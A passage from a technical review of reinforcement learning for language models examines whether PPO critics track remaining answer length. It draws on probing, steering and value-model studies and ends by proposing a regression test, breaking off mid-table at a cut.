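The evidence for a real revision is limited. All 55 cases came from the half of answers on which the probe was less accurate. In one, the forecast jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained. The comparison also did not control for the word "Wait" itself. Because "Wait" usually comes before a long continuation, the probe may have learned to raise its forecast whenever the hidden state shows that it was the last word. This may matter little for a critic, since a value head could learn the same association, but it means that the increases may not show that the model has re-estimated how much work is left.

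The team then tested whether changing the hidden states along the probe's direction changes the length of an answer. This direction is defined by the probe's weights and is the one along which its prediction increases fastest. During generation, they added a multiple of this direction to Llama's hidden states at one layer, a technique called steering. At layer 24, steering in the negative direction reduced the average GSM8K answer from 227 to 155 tokens, and steering in the positive direction increased it to 283. Length changed steadily between these two settings.

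The results were less orderly at other layers. A moderate positive push at layer 8 made answers shorter, while the same push at layer 16 made 67% of them reach the 1,024-token limit. The team chose layer 24 and the range of pushes after seeing these results. They did not measure whether the steered answers were still correct. They also did not try pushes of the same size in random directions, so the effect may not be specific to the length direction. Merzouk and colleagues say steering shows that the direction can control length but does not show that the model normally uses it to decide when to stop. Testing that would require removing the natural activity along this direction during ordinary generation. The experiment steered a policy and did not involve a critic.

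### Planned length and counted length

Engineers who schedule requests on shared servers had already used nonlinear predictors to estimate length from hidden states, because it helps to know which requests will finish soon. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treated length as one of several properties of an answer that might be fixed before the model starts writing. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict properties such as the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps and the animal that would appear in a story.

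The length predictions correlated strongly with actual length for instruction-tuned models and more weakly for their base models. They were also better than the models' own estimates, so the hidden states contained information about length that those estimates did not reflect. When Dong and colleagues asked models how many tokens their answers would take, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with actual length, and most instruction-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better.

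They always had the model choose its most probable next token, so each prompt had a single answer with a fixed length. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples its tokens, so the same prompt leads to answers of many lengths. Their probes were most accurate in the middle layers and somewhat less accurate in the last ones, which again suggests that a newly attached value head receives less information about length than the network contains.

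A probe that predicts total length near the end of an answer may only reflect the number of tokens already written. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish this kind of counting from planning. The LARFT method trains models to write a requested number of words by rewarding answers close to the target and teaching the model to count the words in its own answers. For each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the team tried to predict the final length from the state at the answer's first token and from the state at its last.

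At the first token, a prediction of the final length has to reflect a plan, since nothing has been written yet. This prediction hardly worked in the early layers and improved sharply at around layer 10. At the last token, where the final length equals the elapsed position, it worked well from layer 2 onwards. The network therefore seems to compute elapsed position within its first few layers, but to need more processing to forecast how much is still to come. The training prompts included a target length, and if the probed prompts did too, the apparent plan could partly be the requested number carried forward from the prompt.

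For critics, this makes elapsed position an easier shortcut than a forecast of remaining length.

LARFT also shows in a small experiment that a model can learn about length without acting on it. The team trained some models only to count the words in existing text, then tested how well they followed length instructions. Scores barely changed, going from 40.9 to 40.7 out of 100 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Learning to count did help when reinforcement learning for length followed, as models that had first learned to count then scored 3.9 points higher on average than those that had not.

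### A value model trained on length alone

The Length Value Model of Zhang and colleagues is a separate language model with a value head, rather than a probe, and its training target depends only on remaining length.

Its reward is a cost of 1 − γ for every token, with γ slightly below 1. With n tokens left, the discounted sum of these costs is

G = −(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ)

The return G is 0 when the answer is complete and approaches −1 as the remaining length grows. For γ = 0.997, it is −0.26 with 100 tokens left, −0.95 with 1,000 left and −0.998 with 2,000 left. Beyond a certain length, the differences become too small to be useful, so γ has to suit the answer lengths in the data. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that 99% of answers would have returns above −0.99. They used 0.997 for answers from Qwen2.5 models and 0.9998 for Qwen3. The return reaches −0.99 at about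 1,530 tokens with the first value and at about 23,000 with the second.

The return before a token equals that token's penalty plus γ times the return after it. As with the KL penalty, the temporal-difference error is therefore zero when the remaining length is certain.

The value head is a small two-layer network on the last layer's hidden state, followed by a function that keeps the output between −1 and 0. For training, the team combined 1.42 million Python coding examples, 529,000 chat conversations and 103,000 mathematics problems, and sampled up to 16 answers per prompt. Every token in every answer supplies a training target without manual labeling, since the number of tokens that followed it is known. Training on these complete returns worked better than bootstrapping from the model's own later predictions.

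How the loss averages over tokens turned out to need care. Zhang and colleagues gave every token the same weight. The alternative is to average within each answer first and then across answers, which gives each token a weight of 1/T, where T is the answer's total length. This changes what the model learns, because T depends on tokens after the prefix. With weight w, the prediction that minimises the squared error is

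V(s) = E[w G | s] / E[w | s]

The formula holds for any return, including a reward for correctness. Suppose a prefix leads with equal probability to a correct answer of 500 tokens in total or a wrong one of 2,000. The true value is 0.5. If the critic's loss is averaged within each answer first, the weights are 1/500 and 1/2,000, and the critic learns a value of 0.8. If the long answer is the correct one, it learns 0.2. The way the loss is averaged can therefore, on its own, give a critic an error that depends on length, even when its training data and network are perfect.

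### How accurate the length forecasts are

Accuracy improved steadily with the size of the Length Value Model. When predicting length from the prompt alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter version had average relative errors of 17.0% on mathematics, 29.0% on code and 33.0% on instruction following. At 32 billion parameters, these errors fell to 9.8%, 14.9% and 17.1%.

The errors look small partly because the target was an average over 64 sampled answers to each prompt, which removes most of the randomness from sampling. The team averaged the answers' transformed lengths (1 − γᵀ for an answer of T tokens) and converted the result back into tokens. A separate test on mathematics used the actual lengths of individual answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The relative error was 26.9% when predicting from the prompt and 15.1% when predicting from prefixes partway through an answer, compared with 26.7% for a specialised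 length predictor on the same prefixes. The model therefore predicts the lengths of individual answers fairly well too.

By Jensen's inequality, converting a perfect value model's prediction back into tokens underestimates the expected remaining length whenever that length is uncertain. Suppose an answer has either 100 or 1,900 tokens left, with equal probability, so the expected remaining length is 1,000. At γ = 0.997, the two returns are −0.26 and −0.997, and a perfect value model would predict their average, about −0.63. This converts to about 330 tokens, less than a third of the true expectation. The return flattens out at long lengths, so the possibility of a very long answer lowers the average return much less than it raises the expected length.

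The Length Value Model's output therefore depends on how uncertain the remaining length is, as well as on its expected value. A prefix that certainly has 1,000 tokens left has a value of −0.95, while the uncertain prefix with the same expectation has a value of −0.63. The same problem applies to a discounted reward critic. Researchers who convert its values into lengths would underestimate the expected length whenever the length is uncertain, even if the critic were perfect and every answer correct.

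### Effects of single tokens

The forecasts are fine enough to distinguish between possible next tokens. Zhang and colleagues used this to shorten answers without retraining the model that wrote them. At each step, they calculated a forecast for each of several candidate tokens and raised the probability of those predicted to lead to shorter continuations. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B got 47.5% of problems right on the MATH500 benchmark with an average of 317 tokens. When they instead told the model to stay within a token budget and enforced the limit, accuracy was 39.7% at 333 tokens.

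They also looked for tokens at which the forecast changed abruptly. Words such as "wait", "think" and "try" went with longer forecasts, and "therefore" and "clearly" with shorter ones. This agrees with the probe result for "Wait", although it has the same problem of separating a new estimate from a learned association with the word. (The paper assigns positive temporal-difference errors to the lengthening words. Under its own definition of the return, a forecast that becomes longer than expected should give a negative error.)

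These token-level changes would matter in training with λ below 1, but the Length Value Model has not been tested in such training. Zhang and colleagues proposed two ways to use it in reinforcement learning but tested neither. One adds a length advantage to the task advantage, which deliberately changes what the policy optimises. The other adds γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to each token's reward, where Φ is the length value. When discounted and summed over a whole answer, these additions cancel except for the term from the prompt, which is the same for every answer to that prompt. The ranking of answers therefore stays the same, provided the length model stays frozen and training uses the same γ throughout.

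The Length Value Model shows that a language model with a value head can predict remaining length well when trained to do so, but it does not show that a critic trained to predict reward also learns to predict remaining length.

### Expected reward is readable too

Length would add little to a reward critic whose hidden states already contained a good estimate of the expected reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that the policy's hidden states contain such an estimate. Their method, POISE, replaces the critic with a linear probe on the policy. The probe takes as input the average hidden states over the last few tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, plus three measures of the policy's uncertainty about its next tokens. Its target is the average reward of other answers to the same prompt.

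Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic as large as the policy, trained on the same 4,096 examples. They tested four models on five datasets and measured the success rate on each prompt from eight answers. The probe's predictions correlated better with these rates than the critic's did in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic on a mathematics dataset, and 0.61 and 0.06 on a coding dataset. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it also had information from a finished answer, while this critic received only the prompt.

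Response length alone was a worse predictor than the prompt states, the reasoning states or the uncertainty measures. This is evidence that the probe does not simply treat long answers as a sign of a hard problem. Length may still contribute to the full probe's prediction, since the states at the end of the reasoning also contain information about how much the policy has written. To test this, the team would have had to remove the length information from the states and refit the probe.

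POISE samples two answers per prompt and calculates each answer's baseline from the other's hidden states, so that the baseline is independent of the answer it is applied to. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 50.1% after normal POISE training but 40.7% when each answer's baseline was calculated from its own hidden states. It scored 49.3% after PPO training with a full critic that made a prediction for every prefix.

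POISE predicts the expected reward of a prompt and, like a group baseline, uses the same prediction for every token of an answer. It therefore does not show that the changing value of a partial answer can be read linearly from hidden states. During training on six kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answers shortened from about 6,500 to 4,500 tokens as its reward rose. The 8,192-token cap, the reward and the division of each answer's loss by its length are all more likely explanations for the shortening than length information in the probe.

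### When a critic would use the forecast

A simple head could thus read both remaining length and expected reward from the hidden states of ordinary language models. Whether a head trained on reward would use length depends on how accurate the reward information is. If the states contained the exact chance of success, a head that minimised squared error would need no other information. If they contain only a noisy estimate, and long continuations succeed less often, length improves the prediction and the head should use it.

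Suppose that prefixes with 500 tokens left succeed 80% of the time and those with 2,000 left succeed 50% of the time. A value head with information about only remaining length would predict 0.8 and 0.5, which would be right on average. But a prefix might have 2,000 tokens left because the policy is checking a sound solution. Its true value could then be 0.8, but the head would still predict 0.5. The better the other information in the hidden states, the smaller this error should be. POISE's correlations of around 0.6 to 0.9 for Qwen3-4B suggest that the states contain substantial but imperfect information about reward, although measuring success rates from only eight answers also lowers the correlations.

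Training the critic could shift this balance in either direction. Merzouk and colleagues and Choi and colleagues probed models that had not been trained as critics. Critic training usually updates every layer to predict reward, which could strengthen the length forecast, discard it or merge it with the estimate of success. Probing the policy therefore cannot replace probing the critic trained alongside it.

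For a critic with a linear head, one part of the causal question is easy to test. If w is the head's weight vector and u is a direction of length one in the last layer's states, then moving the state by an amount a along u changes the value by exactly

a (w · u)

If the product w · u is zero, the head ignores that direction. Choosing u is hard because the direction that a probe finds best for predicting length may also carry information about difficulty or success, so a non-zero product would not prove that the critic uses length as such. A convincing test would compare the hidden states of prefixes with equal chances of success but different remaining lengths, as proposed earlier, and check that removing the difference between those states changes the critic's values more than removing a random direction does. It would also have to cover earlier layers, because the network may combine length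 with other evidence before the head receives it.

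## What trained critics have been found to track

A critic trained to predict reward could base its predictions on the difficulty of the prompt, the quality of the reasoning so far, how finished the text looks, or length. Experiments suggest that trained critics mostly predict how often the policy solves the prompt but are poor at judging individual steps. A critic newly copied from a reward model also seems to rate unfinished text too low, and in one study this coincided with a collapse in answer length. None of these experiments measured remaining length, so their evidence about it is indirect.

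### Low values for unfinished text

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe a case in which the critic appears to have shortened answers. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) The ByteDance team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of long reasoning, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics. A verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning before it. With no KL penalty or discount, nothing in the reward favoured short answers except the limit on total length. Yet soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy on AIME problems fell.

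The team had set λ to 0.95 and, like the InstructGPT team, had started the critic from a copy of a reward model. Both habits came from preference training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of training on preference data, lists the same starting point for the critic among its implementation details.

When Yuan and colleagues plotted the critic's output against token position, early tokens had lower values and higher advantages. They attribute this to reward model training, which uses only the score at the end token. A reward model also outputs scores at earlier tokens, but these tend to be low because the text is incomplete. A critic should instead predict the average final reward from each prefix, however incomplete.

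A steady rise in value is almost certainly an error here. With a single reward at the end and no discount, the correct value of a prefix equals the average of the correct values one token later, so it has no upward trend. The average over answers still in progress can drift as other answers finish, but that drift should be downward if long answers are wrong more often, as they are in most tests of reasoning models.

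A rising prediction makes most temporal-difference errors positive, and GAE adds them up. Yuan and colleagues argue that the bias therefore accumulates along the answer and is largest for the earliest tokens. But at λ = 0.95, GAE puts about 95% of its total weight on the next 60 tokens. Accumulation can explain why the last few dozen tokens have lower advantages than the rest, but not why token 100 would differ from token 1,000 in a long answer. That difference would require the critic's values to rise faster near the start.

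### From early advantages to shorter answers

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy comes to favour early tokens and therefore writes less, but this step needs more argument. A positive advantage makes a token more likely and the alternatives at the same position less likely. It does not move probability from late positions to early ones, and answers of every length have early positions. If the critic's error raised the advantage of every possible next token equally, it would cancel like any other baseline.

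The critic's error shortens answers only if it favours tokens that bring the end closer. It can favour the end token because that token's advantage depends on the actual reward and not on a later prediction. Suppose the policy could stop now or write another 300 tokens, with an expected reward of 0 either way. The critic wrongly predicts −0.6 for the current prefix, and its prediction rises by 0.002 with each further token. Stopping then has an average advantage of 0 − (−0.6) = 0.6. At λ = 0.95, continuing has an advantage of about 20 × 0.002 = 0.04. Both advantages are positive, but the update favours stopping because its advantage is larger.

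The temporal-difference error can also favour text that leads up to an ending. Reward models learn from finished answers, so their scores may rise when a text begins to look finished. If the copied critic predicts −0.6 while a solution is in progress and −0.1 once it states a result, the tokens that state the result have an error of +0.5. A sentence such as "Let me check that" has an error near zero, or a negative one if it makes the text look unfinished again. The policy would learn to state a result early, even where checking would have made it more likely to be right.

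If this second explanation is correct, the critic assigns higher values to prefixes that look complete, and position matters only because early prefixes look less complete. The critic's output would also correlate with remaining length, since a text that looks complete usually has little left. Yuan and colleagues averaged their values and advantages by position, so their plots cannot separate an effect of position from an effect of apparent completeness. A better test would compare prefixes that state a result with prefixes of the same token length that do not.

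### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their repaired method value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. Its first change is to pretrain the critic. Before training the policy, they freeze it, sample answers from it, and train the critic on the actual rewards until the critic's error stops falling. With a pretrained critic, answer length no longer collapsed.

This is good evidence that the initial critic caused the collapse, but not that the trend across positions did. A reward model's scores can be on any scale, and a critic whose predictions were all too low would favour the end token even if they showed no trend. Pretraining corrects both the low predictions and the trend, so its success doesn't show which of them caused the collapse. During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as adjustment to the range of the rewards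 and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. The slow phase seemed to matter for accuracy, since AIME scores were 20.6% after 50 steps of pretraining and 30.1% after 100. They fell to 25.1% after 150 steps, which the team attributes to overfitting.

VC-PPO's second change is to use λ = 1 for the critic's training targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With λ below 1, the target mixes the final reward with the critic's own later predictions. At λ = 0.95, the reward's weight is 0.6% when 100 tokens remain and practically zero when 1,000 remain. Information about the reward can still spread to earlier tokens over many updates, but each update moves it back only a few dozen tokens.

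Yuan and colleagues use a derivation to argue that this separation adds no bias, whatever the critic predicts. But the derivation removes only the prediction for the current prefix, so later predictions can still bias the policy when λ is below 1.

The paper's headline result is a rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6% with ordinary PPO to 49.0% with VC-PPO (48.8% in the table of results), but the PPO run had a context limit of about 8,000 tokens and the VC-PPO run had a limit of about 16,000. The next table compares runs at the shorter limit.

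| Method | λ for the policy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | none | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

The text describes experiments that removed each repair in turn, but it reports results only for the run without separate λ values, which scored 29.4%. That run has the same AIME and science scores as the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so it probably used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, no run combined a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 for the critic's targets, and the harm from the decaying reward remains untested. The table does support using a λ slightly below 1 for the policy once the critic is reasonably good.

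VC-PPO's lead over GRPO was much smaller in a later comparison. *Bringing Value Models Back* reports that, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, VC-PPO averaged 50.4% on six mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 50.2%. Many recent experiments also avoid the original problem by starting the critic from a copy of the policy, as Choi and colleagues did for their PPO comparison. Such a critic has no existing tendency to score unfinished answers low, though its first predictions may be wrong in other ways.

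### Values that separate only near the end

Even a critic trained at λ = 1 can seem not to distinguish right answers from wrong ones until near the end. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted a PPO critic's predictions for right and wrong answers to the same mathematics problems. In ten randomly chosen problems, the two sets of curves overlapped until the last few tokens. They call this the "tail effect" and conclude that the critic assigns credit by position instead of by what each step contributes.

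The plots do not establish this, because a perfect critic could produce the same plots. If the outcome is still undecided shortly before the end, answers that end up right and those that end up wrong have similar chances of success until then, so their correct values should overlap.

The size of the gap that a perfect critic would show is easy to derive. Let p be the policy's overall success rate on a problem, and let V be the true value of a prefix at some stage of the answer. Since V is the probability that R = 1 given the prefix, E[VR] = E[V²]. The average value among correct answers is therefore E[V²]/p, and among wrong answers it is (p − E[V²])/(1 − p). Subtracting gives

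gap = Var(V) / (p(1 − p))

The denominator is the variance of the final reward, so the gap equals the share of that variance explained by the prefix. Suppose p = 0.5 and, halfway through, the chance of success has moved to 0.4 in half the answers and 0.6 in the other half. The gap is then 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Even perfect predictions would average 0.52 for answers that turn out right and 0.48 for those that turn out wrong, so the two curves would look hard to tell apart.

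The late separation also fits poorly with the claim about position. A critic that used only elapsed position would give the same value to a right and a wrong answer of equal length, even at the last token. A critic that tells them apart must use something in the text, such as the stated result. The paper describes the critic as overfitting to "semantic cues" near the end.

Wang and colleagues replaced the token-level critic with one that predicts the success rate from the prompt alone, then gave every token in an answer the same advantage. Like a group baseline, this prediction cannot change as an answer gets longer. The predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with success rates measured from 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. They were not extreme enough, at about 0.5 for prompts that the policy never solved and 0.8 for those that it always solved.

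With this critic, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for PPO and 45.0% before training. At 7 billion parameters, the model scored 58.1% with this critic and 56.4% with PPO. *TPPO* repeated the comparison on other models and found smaller gains over PPO, of 1.0 point for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B-Base. A fixed prediction for each prompt can thus work at least as well as a token-level critic, which suggests that the token-level critic's extra predictions were not very useful. Finding out whether they were wrong requires an independent estimate of the true values.

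### Comparisons with Monte Carlo values

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) made such estimates by sampling 256 continuations from each prefix and averaging their rewards. These Monte Carlo estimates have a standard error of at most about 0.03. The paper compared them with the predictions of critics trained alongside RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on mathematics problems.

For the larger model on the MATH dataset, the critic often gave high values to prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to prefixes that almost always did. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the Monte Carlo value started low and rose to about 65% during training. In another test, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as random guessing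 would. The argument about undecided outcomes cannot explain these errors.

The critics did not look undertrained by the usual measure. Their explained variance, the share of the variation in reward that their predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can achieve this without learning anything about individual steps. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that always predicted the prompt's success rate would explain 81% of the variance in reward but would give no information about which of two next steps was better.

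Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found critics whose predictions stayed close to the average reward for each problem. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, trained critics on its answers, and tested them on about 5,000 prefixes from 1,000 mathematics problems. On problems it had not trained on, a critic trained with λ = 1 had an average error of 0.161, compared with 0.164 for using the average reward of 40 answers to each problem as the prediction for all its prefixes. After training on the test problems themselves, the critic's error was still 0.152. Its predictions clustered tightly around the problem averages. Each reference value came from only 20 continuations, so part of every error is sampling noise, but that noise does not explain why the predictions were so close to the averages.

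The prefixes contained usable information that the critic missed. Chen and colleagues also grouped answers by the numbers mentioned so far and predicted each group's average reward. This simple method, Numca, reduced the error to 0.136. It did not help on science questions, where numbers are less useful as markers of progress.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that their critic's error grew as the reasoning progressed. They suggest that the critic had memorised common opening steps and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones. Another possible explanation is that its predictions stayed near the prompt's average success rate, which would also make the error grow. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, a constant prediction of 0.5 is accurate at the start but off by 0.4 once the true value has moved to 0.9 or 0.1. Under either explanation, the error depends on position even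 if the critic does not respond to position.

The way the loss is averaged may also have contributed to the bias. Kazemnejad and colleagues define the critic's loss as an average over the tokens of each answer and then over answers. As shown earlier, this makes the learned values too high if short answers are more often right. This possible source of bias is directly related to length, but the study did not test it.

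The paper's proposed method, VinePPO, replaces the critic during training with averages over nine continuations from each step. It matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates for the smaller model and about a third as many for the larger one. Sampling made each update slower, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy 3.0 times as fast for the smaller model and 1.5 times as fast for the larger one. The two methods differed only in their value estimates, so the critic's errors slowed PPO's training.

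### Changes within an answer

*TPPO* (October 2026) tested whether a critic's prediction moves in the right direction as an answer proceeds. The paper trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with PPO, using λ = 1 and a cap of 8,192 tokens. At each of five checkpoints, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 64 training prompts. The paper then estimated the true value at nine points in every answer, from 10% to 90% of its length, by sampling 128 continuations from each point.

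Between neighbouring points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the policy found a solution at x = 0 and then wrongly claimed that it was the only one. The Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. The outcome was settled well before the critic's prediction reflected it, so a critic's late separation of correct and incorrect answers can't always be explained by the outcome being undecided until then.

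Many of the true changes were small. Kazemnejad and colleagues had also found that most reasoning steps barely alter the chance of success. Because the direction of a tiny change is hard to estimate even from 128 continuations, the TPPO team repeated the analysis using only changes larger than one standard error. In a separate test with a fixed policy, this restriction raised a standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%, so noise in the reference values is not the main reason for the poor result.

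The final accuracy of 45.91% is roughly three standard errors below chance if the intervals are treated as independent, though they come from only 64 prompts. A critic that ignored everything within the answer would be right about half the time, so the lower accuracy suggests that something systematic moves the predictions the wrong way. One possible cause is drift with position. If the true value usually rises slightly and occasionally drops sharply, most changes can be positive even though the average change is zero. A critic whose predictions drifted slowly downwards would then be wrong more often than right. Plotting the average change in the critic's predictions and in the Monte Carlo estimates against elapsed position would test this explanation.

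The team's remedy changes how the critic constructs its predictions. For a reward of 1 or 0, Bayes' rule says how each new token y_t should change the value:

logit V(s_{t+1}) − logit V(s_t) = log [P(y_t | s_t, R = 1) / P(y_t | s_t, R = 0)]

Here logit V is log(V/(1 − V)). A token raises the value if it is more common in continuations that succeed than in those that fail. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers up from the start of the answer, and converts the sum into a probability. The critic is still trained only on the final reward.

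With the fixed policy, this critic's directional accuracy was still close to chance, at 52.7%, or 53.9% for the larger changes. The advantages computed from the critic improved much more. At the last four checkpoints of normal training, they matched the Monte Carlo advantages in sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% under PPO to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base.

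Adding up the critic's outputs could also let errors build up as the answer gets longer. If the output for each token were too high by 0.001 on average, the total would be too high by 1 after 1,000 tokens, enough to turn a prediction of 0.5 into 0.73. Training on the final reward should discourage this. TPPO's predictions were more accurate than PPO's at every position tested, but their error grew towards the end of the answer, so drift is worth checking.

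### Better evidence and better targets

If a critic relies on length or the prompt average because it can't judge the reasoning, better evidence should reduce that reliance. Venkatraman and colleagues provided such evidence by giving their critic information that the policy does not receive. The critic received the correct answer for a set of reasoning puzzles, the completed grid for Sudoku, and the policy's three other answers to the same prompt, with their rewards, for a task about predicting what programs do. All these inputs meet the paper's independence condition for baselines.

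The extra information increased explained variance on every task. Sudoku had the largest increase and the largest gain in reward. A critic with the grid only has to compare entries, while a critic without it must determine whether a partly filled puzzle can still be solved, which amounts to solving much of it. The researchers used λ = 1, so the critic could help the policy only by making its updates less noisy.

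Giving a critic a reference solution should make length less useful as a clue, because the critic can check progress directly. Other answers to the same prompt might make length more useful, because they show how long the policy usually takes. They could improve the critic's forecast of remaining length as well as its estimate of success, and no experiment has separated these uses.

Venkatraman and colleagues also tested a safeguard against poor critics called TETHER, which mixes the critic's prediction with the average reward of the other answers:

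baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other rewards + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the method moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards. On all four tasks, TETHER did better than the critic alone. The team suggests using a different ρ for each range of token positions, since the critic may become more reliable as a puzzle fills up. This would also reduce any position-dependent errors wherever they made the predictions worse than the group average.

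A critic may also need more computation. An ordinary critic computes a value in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues from complexity theory that some value functions require more sequential steps than any such network can perform, however wide it is. This result concerns constructed worst cases and does not show that the values in mathematics problems are among them. The experiments are consistent with it. Ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had nearly the same error after training on a fixed policy's answers, and the results varied considerably between random seeds.

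The proposed generative critic writes an assessment before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate, and questions about the problem's difficulty, the policy's ability, and any progress, errors or confusion in the partial solution. The prompt does not mention length. In a test, the generative critic picked the best of several candidate next segments more often than the ordinary critic did.

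| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The ordinary critic did better than chance here, so trained critics can contain some information about individual steps. In VinePPO, the critic did no better than chance for most of training. The difference may be because this critic was pretrained on a fixed policy, while the one in VinePPO had to follow a policy that kept changing.

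The generative critic's squared error was 20% lower than the ordinary critic's on familiar mathematics problems and 49% lower on science questions from outside its training data. The larger reduction on the science questions suggests that it relied less on features specific to the training problems, which could include their typical answer lengths. A policy trained with it averaged 51.9% on the benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO, but each update took about 2.1 times as much compute as in ordinary PPO.

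*Start Classifying* keeps the single pass but changes the training target. The critic divides the range of possible rewards into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each. Its target is a narrow bell curve around the observed reward, and PPO receives only the average of the predicted distribution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.7%. A version with just two bins, for success and failure, scored 15.5%, so treating the reward as a category does not by itself explain the gain.

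In a paired example from the paper, the predicted distribution was spread out on early prefixes. On later prefixes, it was concentrated near 1 if the answer was right and near 0 if it was wrong. A critic should behave this way if the text gradually reveals the outcome. The ordinary critic's clearest fault was overestimating the chance of success on prefixes that were likely to fail.

A critic whose predictions vary too little can appear to respond to length. Suppose the true value is 0.1 for prefixes with long continuations and 0.9 for those with short ones, but the critic predicts 0.4 and 0.6. It overestimates the long group and underestimates the short group, both by 0.3, so its errors correlate strongly with remaining length. Yet the critic might be using only a weak estimate of success and no information about length.

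### A direct test for length

No published study appears to have made the comparison proposed earlier, between prefixes with equal true values but different remaining lengths. The TPPO study comes closest to providing the necessary data. It required about 590,000 continuations per method at each checkpoint, and every continuation has a length as well as a reward. Averaging the lengths for each prefix would give its expected remaining length with almost no extra computation.

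An experimenter could then fit this regression across many prefixes:

V̂ = a_prompt + g(V_MC) + b e + c n̄ + residual

V̂ is the critic's prediction, V_MC the Monte Carlo value, e the elapsed position and n̄ the average remaining length of the continuations. The function g can be any smooth curve, which allows for a critic that predicts too low at all lengths. The term a_prompt is a separate constant for each prompt, so the comparison is between prefixes of answers to the same problem. If c is −0.00005, then among prefixes with the same chance of success and the same elapsed position, the critic's prediction is 0.05 lower for every additional 1,000 tokens expected to remain.

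The continuations must come from the same policy as the critic's training data, with the same sampling settings, length cap and reward. V_MC then includes any legitimate effect of the cap. If training uses a discount or subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, V_MC must include those too. The correct value of c is zero under all these rules.

The design needs prefixes from several answers to each prompt. Within a single answer, position rises as remaining length falls, so their effects are hard to separate. The experimenter should look for pairs of prefixes at similar positions, such as one from a solution about to conclude and one from a solution that has just restarted, and sample more if such pairs are rare.

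Noise in V_MC could make the critic appear to track length when it doesn't. Suppose the critic responds only to the true value, and longer continuations tend to fail. Among prefixes with the same V_MC, those with longer continuations will then tend to have slightly lower true values, because V_MC is noisy. The critic will rate them lower, and the regression will attribute the difference to length. With 128 continuations, the standard error of V_MC can be as high as 0.044. Sampling more continuations reduces the problem. The experimenter can also split the continuations in half and use the estimate from one half to correct for noise in the other, a standard technique called instrumental variables.

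The second stage tests causation by removing the length direction from the critic's hidden states. The experimenter fits this direction on separate prompts, after accounting for V_MC and e, then recomputes V̂ and c. If removing it brings c close to zero and removing random directions does not, length information probably contributes to the critic's output. If c stays the same, the critic may be responding to something that accompanies long continuations, such as repetition.

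Two comparison models would show whether the test works. The Length Value Model, trained only on remaining length, should have a strongly negative c, and so should an unpretrained copy of a reward model if it favours text that looks complete. Repeating the measurement while that copy learns to predict reward would show how quickly the dependence disappears and whether any of it remains after training.

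## How advantage estimation turns critic errors into longer or shorter answers

A critic whose value estimates wrongly depend on length can influence the policy only through the advantages. This error can shorten answers, lengthen them or have no effect on average, depending on λ and on whether the critic's estimates for unfinished text are too low or too high.

### A value that rises for no reason

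Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever it writes and whenever it stops, and usually writes 400 tokens. The true value is 0.5 throughout, so every token's true advantage is 0. The critic predicts 0.3 before the first token and raises its prediction by 0.001 with each token, reaching about 0.7 at the end. The table gives the average advantage that tokens at different positions receive when γ = 1 and a verifier gives a reward of 1 or 0.

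| Tokens already written | Critic's prediction | Average advantage, λ = 0.95 | Average advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
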